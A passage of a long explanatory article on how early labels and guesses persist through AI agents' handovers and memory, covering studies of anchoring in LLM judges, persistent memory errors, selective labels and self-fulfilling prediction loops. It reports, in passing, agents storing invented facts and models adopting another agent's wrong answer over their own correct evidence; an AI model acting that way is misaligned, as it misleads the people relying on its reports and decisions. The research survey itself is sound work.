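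Simply pushing agents to revise more often would cause other mistakes. When Gogleva and colleagues showed models results that could not separate the two causes, the models usually picked the numerically closer one instead of calling the results uninformative. Some then gave up a hypothesis without good reason.

### Which safeguards would have reached the faults?

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have observed each error and acted on the part of the system that contained the error. Several safeguards could qualify for the same run, but Claude marked only one as the most direct.

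| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached, out of 95 | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
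| Tests with a definite right answer | 20 | 8 |

Provenance is the record of where a stored fact came from, what evidence supported it and when it was recorded. It was the most direct safeguard more often than any other, largely because many agents had invented facts that a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. All these figures are judgments about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

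Recording where the "low priority" label came from would help with both double counting and lost doubt, because it would show that the label rests on one message. An independent judge could also help, but only if it reads the customer's later messages. If it sees just the label and the current request, it has no more information than the agent it is checking.

### Does showing the old label cause the error?

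Agents might neglect later evidence even without an early label, so measuring the label's effect requires presenting the same case with and without it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using data from the communications company Infobip. The data consist of 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance, each labelled by a person. A small model had already classified the samples, about half of them correctly.

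GPT-4.1 then judged the samples again. Of the 222 that the small model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it saw no earlier judgment and 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier wrong label.

For the 219 samples that the small model had got right, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and showed it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier judgment. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly on its own. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

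Anchoring, the pull of an earlier judgment beyond what the evidence behind it warrants, explains only part of why the mistakes lasted. GPT-4.1 repeated the small model's exact mistake in 81.5% of the 222 cases when it saw the old label, and in 65.8% when it didn't. Hiding an old label therefore helps, but a second model will often make the same mistake from the same evidence.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies. One instruction required GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, and the other warned it to disregard earlier judgments.

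| | No added instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected, earlier label hidden | 21.6% | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| Old errors corrected, earlier label shown | 11.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Correct judgments changed to the wrong label shown | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 better at correcting errors in both conditions, but the label still lowered its correction rate by about 14 percentage points. The reasoning also did not clearly protect judgments that were already right. The warning protected those better, and overall accuracy on them stayed at 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

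The warning did not help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 gave one summary a mark out of five. An earlier low score lowered that mark by 0.43 points without the warning, 0.46 with it, and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

The compliance experiment used one older model and one company's data. The prompt that showed the earlier label also mentioned an earlier attempt, so the label may not account for the whole effect. Every label shown was wrong, so the experiment could not measure any benefit from correct labels.

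Another agent's message can mislead newer models too. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, the evidence needed to answer a question, with or without a message from another agent. The message led the models to get 297 (11.1%) of 2,667 answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. In 77 of 82 such cases that were audited, the model had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. In the written reasoning that the researchers examined, the models often cited the correct evidence but still followed the wrong answer.

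Models were about as likely to follow a wrong message even when the researchers called it an unverified tool output. Letting a model answer before it saw the message didn't solve the problem either.

A label may weaken as it passes along a chain of agents, particularly if the agents use different models. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) examined handovers in which one agent passed its view of a case to the next. When that view differed from what the receiving agent would have concluded alone, the receiver changed it 42% of the time, and larger disagreements led to larger corrections. Receivers copied the earlier view 53% of the time when they were built on a different model from the earlier agent, compared with 76% when they were built on the same one.

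### Why a new customer is a hard case

Anchoring seems to be strongest when a model has no confident answer of its own. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a suggested number did not sway the open model gpt-oss-120B on a general-knowledge question it could already answer. When the question was about an invented quantity, the model answered with almost exactly the suggested number. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that confident models resisted anchors whether or not their confidence was justified.

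A new customer is much closer to the invented quantity than to the general-knowledge question, because the model's training provided no information about that customer. The model therefore has little information to weigh against the label.

Better reasoning may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models anchored less during price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor.

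### Diagnosis momentum

Doctors have long worried about the same problem, which they call diagnosis momentum. A tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next, although nobody has added evidence. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined handovers from triage nurses to physicians in 108,019 visits to emergency departments for US veterans.

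All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a clot in the lung, which calls for different tests. A nurse recorded the reason for the visit before the physician saw the patient. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of visits where it didn't. When physicians did test for a clot, they did so about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often in those visits (78.0% versus 71.1%).

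Physicians found a clot during 0.08% of the visits with heart failure in the note, compared with 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, the rates were 1.2% and 1.1%, which did not differ significantly. The note therefore seems to have delayed diagnosis without indicating a lower risk. The 30-day estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a drop in risk as large as the drop in testing, about a third.

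The study could not show that the note itself changed the physicians' decisions. Nurses did not mention heart failure at random, and they may have known things about the patient that the records left out. Patients who blamed their symptoms on heart failure may also have told both the nurse and the physician. Ly and colleagues did not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and only 2.5% of the patients were women. The study looked at a single handover, so it can't show whether certainty builds up over several.

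Language models appear to be much worse than clinicians at using what patients say later in a conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rate the urgency of cases from conversations between nurses and patients. The models saw more of the conversation at each stage and could choose when to commit to a rating. The researchers scored agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 50 simulated conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three clinicians each scored at least 0.887.

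The models' ratings depended mainly on the opening exchange about the patient's complaint, and removing later parts of the conversation barely changed them. Yet two of the models could pick out warning signs from those later parts when asked, so they could apparently interpret this information but did not use it in their ratings. Turning on extended reasoning did not solve the problem.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, but it differs from the effect of a stored label. They asked the model for a new rating at each stage without showing it the previous one. When they moved the opening complaint to the end, the score also returned to its usual level once the model had seen the whole conversation. The models seem to give too much weight to the complaint wherever it appears. A support agent could make the same mistake with a customer's first message without a label, and a label would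 then add to the error.

A case in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) is closer to diagnosis momentum. A model diagnosed an infection, kept that diagnosis through three rounds of work, and never identified the main problem, which was relapsed bone-marrow disease. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that gathering information over several rounds doesn't guarantee that a model will reconsider its first answer.

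### When is an early label worth keeping?

Deleting every early label would also discard useful information. In the worked example, an agent that can see neither the first message nor the label should put the chance of low value at 30%. If it learns that the label exists and what it was based on, it should raise that estimate to 56%. If the agent can read the first message, a label based only on that message adds no evidence. A label is therefore most useful when it records either something later agents can't see, such as a phone call, or the judgment of someone who understood the evidence better.

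Gong and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. Messages from another agent helped a great deal when the receiving model had no evidence of its own. When the model had good evidence, the help and harm from messages almost cancelled out. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

Even so, removing the messages was a bad policy overall. Suppose removing a wrong message raises accuracy by g points and removing a right one lowers it by l points. Removal then improves accuracy only if the share of wrong messages among those removed is above l / (g + l). On a task of writing database queries, g was 10.9 and l was 20.7, so at least 66% of the removed messages had to be wrong. The first agent was wrong 61% of the time on that task, so deleting all its messages would have done slightly more harm than good. On a reading task where it was wrong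 only 13% of the time, the threshold was 94%.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to customer labels, because the messages contained reasoning as well as an answer, while a bare "low" gives a later agent no reasoning to use. In one group of questions, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6 helped the receiving model on 22 items, and in 86% of those the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

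The label would be more useful if the agent stored "56%, based on one short message" beside it. A later agent could then see that the label adds no evidence beyond the message, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest current models would weigh the two almost correctly. Whether 56% is enough to justify slower service depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

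## How does a mistake last in an agent's memory from one session to the next?

A note such as "56%, based on one short message" helps later agents only if it survives in persistent memory. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing memory systems typically store one definite conclusion per observation and discard the alternatives. In the paper's example, an agent gets repeated timeouts from an online service and stores "API X failed", although the service may only have been limiting requests temporarily. In later sessions the agent avoids the service, so it never makes the call that would show the service is working.

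### How a guess becomes a stored fact

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design, in which software cuts a conversation into pieces and a language model extracts the key facts from each. When a new question arrives, the software finds the stored facts that most resemble it and adds them to the model's prompt. Many systems also summarise stored entries, remove duplicates and resolve contradictions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a feedback loop, because the agent's decisions determine what it stores and the stored text influences its later decisions.

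Each stage of this loop can make a guess look more like a fact. When the agent writes a note, a prompt that asks for facts may lead it to shorten "probably a small account" to "small account". A later summary of ten sessions may keep that conclusion and drop the one-line message it was based on. When the agent searches its notes for account size, it will find the conclusion but may miss the customer's question about log-ins for a finance team, which may suggest a larger account but never mentions size. The agent then serves the customer as a small account, and the next summary draws on the record of that service.

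A system could stop a mistake from lasting by validating each memory entry, which means checking it before the agent relies on it, but relatively few researchers study this step. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents and related topics by the stages they cover. They found that 269 covered retrieval and 200 covered writing to memory, but only 87 covered validation.

Data on real users suggest that first conclusions about a person are often premature. In *Not Yet in the Profile*, Kim, Shah and Wang (2026) studied cases where a user gave a low rating to a book in a genre they usually rated highly. After 64% of these low ratings, the user rated a book in the same genre 4 or higher within ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating is therefore some evidence of a change in taste, but a profile that recorded "no longer likes fantasy" each time would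 often be wrong. The 64% probably overstates how often it would be wrong, since a user whose taste has cooled may still enjoy one book in ten.

### Following one error for twelve turns

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced what happens after a false statement enters memory. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about users' preferences, plans, routines, decisions, constraints and personal profiles. At turn 3 they replaced the assistant's answer with a prepared one. Each conversation had two prepared answers, almost identical except that one contained a false statement.

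The false statement can affect later turns because the memory system may store it or because the user may believe it and base the next question on it. To separate these effects, the researchers ran each conversation in four versions, varying which answer went to the memory system and which went to the simulated user, a larger language model that wrote the questions.

| | User responds to the correct answer | User responds to the false answer |
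|---|---|---|
| **Memory receives the correct answer** | Clean version | Error enters through the user's questions |
| **Memory receives the false answer** | Error enters through memory | Error enters both ways |

Each version then continued independently. The effect of a route is the error rate in its version minus the error rate in the clean version.

When the error entered both ways, the share of ordinary replies containing it one turn later was 58 percentage points higher than in the clean version for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 64 points higher for another, OLMo3-7B. After 12 turns, the differences had shrunk to 4 and 7 points, so someone reading the conversation might well conclude that the error had gone.

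The error often persisted after it stopped appearing in the model's ordinary replies. Later questions tended to concern other things, so the model had fewer chances to repeat the false statement. The researchers therefore also searched the stored text and asked the model directly about the fact at every turn, without letting these test questions affect the conversation. Both checks still found the error after it had disappeared from the ordinary replies. One turn after the error, each token (a word or part of one) of the false answer was also on average 6.6 times as likely, relative to the correct answer, as in the clean version for Qwen, and 3.1 times as likely for OLMo.

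Memory accounted for most of the lasting effect. The user's questions mattered less, and mainly when they returned to the subject. When an error could carry over through both memory and the user's questions, the combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects, probably because the second route adds little once the error has come in through the first.

How long an error lasted also depended on the kind of fact. False preferences lasted longest in Qwen and false plans in OLMo, while errors about profiles and decisions generally faded faster or fluctuated. A "low priority" label is closest to a profile or a decision, so this experiment gives no reason to think it would last especially long in conversational memory, though it wouldn't fade if it were stored in a database field.

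The study can't show how often mistakes enter memory, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false answer put the mistake into memory and the correct answer didn't. That left 125 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. Both models are small by current standards, and 12 turns of simulated chat differ greatly from months of dealings with a real customer. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on which model judged the replies, though. When a second model rechecked all 35,280 judgments, error rates were lower, but the decline and the dominance of memory were the same.

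### What it took to remove the error

Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs on Qwen, made three turns after the error. Without a repair, Qwen gave the false statement in response to direct questions 17.8 percentage points more often than in the clean version, averaged over the turns that followed.

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
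| The conversation history | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| The stored memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The effects of the two repairs made separately add up to almost exactly the effect of making both together, which suggests that each fixes a part of the problem that the other doesn't. If a company corrects an agent's notes about a customer but leaves the old conversation in its context, some of the mistake will probably persist.

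These are best-case figures because the researchers knew which statement was false, when it entered the conversation and how the conversation would have gone without it. A company usually knows none of this, and it may also have to repair databases and other systems outside the agent.

### Rewriting the memory or keeping separate entries

In the main experiment, a model rewrote the whole memory after every turn, and the false statement gradually dropped out. Xiao and colleagues also tested a memory that stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. The false statement stayed in that memory for as long as they checked. However, they compared only the stored text, and an old entry does no harm on a turn when it isn't retrieved.

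Rewriting seems better by this measure, but *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update can remove errors simply by discarding history, which removes true facts too. The paper follows a small model's rewritten summary through one simulated science task. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, when the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty.

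The next update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, although the same observation contradicted both. Later the location became wrong again, even though the agent hadn't moved. The claim about the pot stayed in memory through several more sightings of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it shows that a corrected error can return but not how often that happens.

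Rewriting memories can also create mistakes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn past work into general written lessons. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had solved every time without memory, so flawed source material couldn't explain any decline. Its accuracy on those puzzles fell to about 54% when it revised its lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all 19 at once.

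Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate a drop in accuracy, because the model may have solved some of them by luck. The researchers therefore ran the experiment ten more times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten passes of revision, a smaller but still large drop.

Stronger models, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their own notes, improved at first and then declined.

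| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

By step 400, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better than it had with no memory.

Some of the damage came from lessons that no longer included the conditions under which they applied. On a simulated shopping site, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the item. Deleting that single routine raised the success rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents merged lessons from unrelated tasks, and that lessons drawn from a narrow range of examples failed on slight variations.

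To find out which part of updating memory causes the harm, researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and limited what it could see or change.

| What the agent could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
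| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' numbers don't clearly support their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites gained about 7 points while the agent could still see its old lessons, and hiding those lessons gained another 20. Seeing earlier lessons may have led the agent to write similar ones, much as seeing a label anchors a later judgment.

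Puzzle lessons differ from notes about a customer, so these effects may be larger or smaller for customer notes. But an agent that keeps a running summary of a customer also rewrites it repeatedly, so keeping the original messages beside it is probably safer. Separate entries preserve an error for longer, but they also preserve the evidence a later agent would need to correct it. Raw records grow without limit, however, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to condense them.

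### Rules that can return after deletion

Raw records are less reliable when an earlier mistake affected the events they describe. If someone deletes the support agent's rule that customers who open with a short question rarely buy much, the agent can infer it again at its next review from the remaining records of customers it neglected.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* tests a design meant to limit this kind of repeated error. The agent keeps records of what it did and how each task ended. For a new task, it either uses similar records directly or draws guidance from them that it discards afterwards. The researchers ran three models through ten rounds of memory updates on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Agents with this design succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused raw records and 49.0% for agents that stored only inferred rules.

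A closer comparison varied only whether the agent kept its guidance. Discarding the guidance helped in all four settings tested. On household tasks, it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Screening the rules worked less well than discarding them. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, a rules-only agent's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the approved rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance cut its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

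These results support discarding inferred rules, but they don't establish that one bad rule leads to others, since all the damage could come from reusing the same rule. The evidence that bad rules lead to new ones is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that used it went worse than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, rules derived from runs with a suspect rule in view were more often suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, hard tasks could produce the same pattern if agents tend to retrieve the same rules for them.

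Deliberately wrong rules also did little visible harm in a single round. On 30 office-style tasks, an agent succeeded 20% of the time with wrong rules, 23% with no rules, and 40% with correct rules. The gap between wrong rules and none was about one task. Discarding guidance can't fully prevent a mistake from being reproduced, because even temporary guidance affects the records the agent keeps.

### Storing rival conclusions with probabilities

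Liao and colleagues try to keep an agent from recording a guess as a fact. Their system, BeliefMem, can store several candidate conclusions about the same thing in one entry, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When the agent retrieves the entry, it sees the candidates with their confidence values.

If a candidate has confidence p and new supporting evidence has strength d, the new confidence is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, if "small account" has confidence 0.70, a supporting message of strength 0.5 raises it to 0.85. If the message instead supports a rival candidate, such as "large account", confidence in "small account" drops to 0.25 and the system keeps the old value as history.

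BeliefMem did better on average than the other memory systems in two tests. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers to questions about long conversations, while the best rival scored 41.0. On simulated household tasks, it succeeded 59.9% of the time with half of the training records and 58.7% with all of them. The best rival succeeded 54.0% of the time, and an agent without memory 22.4%.

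When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion for each item, success on the household tasks fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. This drop probably overstates how much recording doubt helps. Several rival systems also store single conclusions and did much better than 28.7%, so the cut-down version may have been unusually weak.

The researchers also tested correction directly by planting 102 false entries and then giving the memory a mix of helpful and misleading observations. BeliefMem came to rank the correct conclusion above the false one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions, and it needed 4.75 updates on average to do so.

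*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that kept the same record of what they had seen. One version also tracked where unseen objects might be, and it did consistently better. The benefit seems to come from recording uncertainty, not just from remembering more.

BeliefMem's numbers are still a poor guide to how much to doubt an entry. A language model supplies the evidence strengths, and Liao and colleagues say the stored values aren't calibrated probabilities. New entries must start between 0.7 and 0.9, so the system would record the 56% guess from the earlier example as at least 70%.

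The update formula also double counts evidence, because it treats every piece as independent. If the agent gives the short message, the label and the handover note a strength of 0.7 each, its confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.91 to 0.97. The rule for contrary evidence can lower confidence too much, since one stray observation can cut it from 0.99 to 0.25 even when the conclusion is well supported.

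Writing and merging entries also takes more computation than in simpler systems, and storage grows with the number of candidates and old versions. BeliefMem returns at most four candidates per item, which limits how much the agent has to read. In the conversation test, it used fewer tokens per answer than the main competing systems.

Kim and colleagues propose keeping unconfirmed guesses about a user out of the profile that the working agent reads. In their system, a second model stores possible interpretations of new behaviour in a separate buffer until later evidence supports one. That model also keeps rules for each user about how much evidence is enough. The system beat several others on three personalisation tasks when all had the same space for the profile, and removing either the buffer or the rules made almost every result worse.

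A buffer may suit customer labels better than visible probabilities, because an agent can't anchor on a guess it never sees. But both designs depend on later evidence. If the label "small account" is in a buffer and the customer stops writing, the memory receives no new messages that could confirm or correct it.

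## Why does a wrongly neglected customer leave no sign of the mistake?

A customer who stops writing gives the agent no new evidence. The company still finds out whether that customer renews, but renewal figures may never expose a bad label, for two separate reasons.

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In other cases, a company observes the outcome, but its own treatment of the customer helped to produce it. If a company labels a good customer as likely to leave, and slow service then drives that customer away, the company records the departure it expected.

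### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call the bank's problem "selective labels". Here "labels" means the outcomes a model learns from, not classifications such as "low priority". *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) define the problem formally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. Let Y* be the true outcome, such as repayment, and D the decision, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means refusal. The recorded outcome Y equals Y* if D = 1 and is missing if D = 0.

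*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only if the person is accepted. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could show which, but a refused borrower has no repayment record to find because the loan was never made.

Collecting more data on accepted cases doesn't help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on these cases estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of an outcome among accepted people with recorded details X. The bank needs P(Y | X), the chance among everyone with those details.

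Suppose that half of the applicants with a certain credit record would repay 90% of the time and the other half 50%. Loan officers can tell them apart at interview and lend only to the safer half. The bank's data will show a repayment rate of 90%, while the true rate for that credit record is 70%. Data from more loans will make the bank more certain of the 90% figure without correcting it.

If a lender never accepts a certain kind of applicant, it has no data on them, and any prediction about them is extrapolation. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows that a lender may even have good reason to stop accepting a group. In Wei's model, applicants are indistinguishable and the lender values future gains less than present ones. The best policy is to accept applicants until the estimated success rate falls below a threshold, then stop. The lender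 then sees no new outcomes, so its estimate never changes, and an unlucky early run can shut out a good group permanently. By contrast, a lender that cares only about its long-run average return should always keep some chance of accepting applicants.

Missing outcomes also distort tests of a model's accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved borrowers systematically misstate a credit model's accuracy for all applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) that tests that use only observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

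The resulting error doesn't always hurt the group that was treated badly. In the baseline model of Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more the trained algorithm favours that group. A bank that holds one town to a stricter standard approves only that town's safest applicants, so a model trained on their repayments would rate the town too highly. But when bad treatment itself worsens the outcome, the data tend to confirm the original judgment.

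### How slow service makes a wrong label look right

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, and its agent has labelled 2,000 of them "low priority", half wrongly. With normal service, 80% of the wrongly labelled customers would renew, but with slow service only 50% do. The correctly labelled customers renew at 30% either way.

| Customers | Number | Renewals if everyone got normal service | Actual renewals |
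|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Rightly labelled | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Not labelled | 8,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,500 | 7,200 |

The company can't see the first two rows separately. It sees that 800 of its 2,000 low-priority customers (40%) renewed, compared with 80% of the rest. The label looks accurate, although the company lost 300 customers because of the slow service it led to. With normal service, 55% of the labelled group would have renewed, so 25 points of the 40-point gap come from a real difference between customers and the other 15 from the slow service.

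Examining individual departures would not help much. Of the 1,200 labelled customers who left, about 900 would have left anyway, and their records may look just like those of the other 300.

This is also a problem of missing outcomes. Let Y* be whether a customer would renew with normal service, and let D = 1 mean that they got it. Y* is observed only when D = 1, so it is missing for all 2,000 labelled customers, just as repayment is missing for refused borrowers. The renewal field in the database instead shows whether the customer renewed after slow service, which an analyst can easily mistake for Y*.

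*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) proves that a harmful policy based on a model's predictions can improve a standard measure of the model's accuracy. In its example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients when a model predicts short survival because their tumours are growing fast. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients lose the most. They die sooner, and the model separates short survivors from long survivors better than before.

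The measure is the AUC, which for renewals is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who renews above a randomly chosen one who leaves, with ties counting as half. In the renewal example, the label's AUC would be 0.61 if everyone got normal service. Giving the labelled group slow service raises it to 0.66.

The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one yes-or-no treatment. Before the model is deployed, either everyone is treated or nobody is. Afterwards, treatment depends on the feature, and the mix of people stays the same. If the treatment never hurts anyone and the model reserves it for people with good prospects, the AUC can't fall. If everyone was treated before, a rise in AUC means the policy did harm. By the same logic, a company that used the label to offer struggling customers extra help should want its AUC to fall, because customers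 predicted to leave would stay.

Comparing predicted rates with actual ones is more informative. A company that had measured a 55% renewal rate for this kind of customer before the label existed would notice the drop to 40%. Prices or competitors could also explain the drop, but the steady 80% among other customers would make those explanations less likely. The support agent in the running example, though, wrote only "low", so the company has no predicted rate to check.

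### How retraining strengthens the label

Companies often respond to a gap between predictions and outcomes by retraining the model on recent data. Here, retraining would lower the prediction from 55% to 40% and so remove the clue to the mistake.

Suppose the company gives slow service to any kind of customer with a predicted renewal rate below 50%. This group's predicted rate would be 55% based on data from before the label, but it is 40% based on data from after, so next year's customers of the same kind get slow service too. They also renew at 40%, so each year adds records that seem to confirm the prediction.

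If the company had started by predicting that 55% of these customers would renew, it would have given them normal service and 55% would have renewed, so either prediction comes true once the company acts on it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the general theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. A model is stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the outcomes it produces itself.

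Both 40% and 55% are stable in the example. If the loss is squared prediction error, the 40% model is also optimal, with an average loss of 0.24 compared with 0.2475, because outcomes further from an even split are easier to predict. Optimality therefore doesn't measure how many customers the company keeps, unless the loss includes that number.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which retraining settles on a single stable model:

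- The loss function is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate β.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, at a rate of at least γ.
- A change in the model shifts the distribution of people and outcomes by at most ε times the size of that change, and ε is less than γ/β.

"Performative Prediction" shows by counterexample that retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails. It also proves that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when predictions have little effect on outcomes.

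The service cutoff violates the third condition because predictions of 49.9% and 50.1% are almost identical but lead to renewal rates 15 points apart. As a result, the example can have two stable predictions, and which one the company ends up with depends on the agent's first guess.

If service varies gradually with the prediction, retraining does less damage. Suppose two kinds of customer would renew at 60% and 40% with equal service. For every point a prediction is above or below 50%, the resulting service raises or lowers the actual rate by a fifth of a point. Acting on the first model's predictions then moves the rates to 62% and 38%. After one retraining they become 62.4% and 37.6%, and with further retraining they settle at 62.5% and 37.5%, so the predicted gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 25 and stops there.

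All this assumes the company observes every outcome after each round. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* and show that retraining only on accepted cases can move the model as far from the right answer as its settings allow.

In one proof, every applicant would repay a loan, but the bank's model has only one adjustable number, and changing it raises the rating of one kind of applicant while lowering the rating of the other. The bank accepts only the rarer kind, a tenth of all applicants. Since they all repay, retraining raises their rating as far as possible, which lowers the rating of the other nine-tenths as far as possible. Predictions don't affect applicants' behaviour here, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of those the bank rejected. The model is deliberately crude, but one that could rate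 the two kinds separately would still have no data on the larger group.

### A feedback loop in police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a loop in which decisions change only what gets recorded. Its model has one police officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

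The assumptions favour the police department. Officers discover crime at its true rate, and patrols don't alter that rate. The department keeps only a count of crimes, and in the basic version it counts only those its officers discover.

Even so, the department can't learn that two areas have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues show that when the rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one area or the other ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100%.

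Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the department ignores 90% of the crimes its officers find there, so the records grow in proportion to the true rates. In simulations based on data from Oakland, the results of the commercial program PredPol varied wildly from run to run without this correction and fluctuated around the right rates with it.

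A similar correction could help a company whose sales agent spends most of its time on the kinds of customer that have bought most often. But it works only if every kind of customer gets some attention, and it can't recover renewals already lost to slow service.

### What a company can learn without an experiment

A company could measure the loss directly by ignoring the label for a randomly chosen holdout group of customers. Without a holdout group, the best evidence often comes from comparing decision-makers who treat similar people differently.

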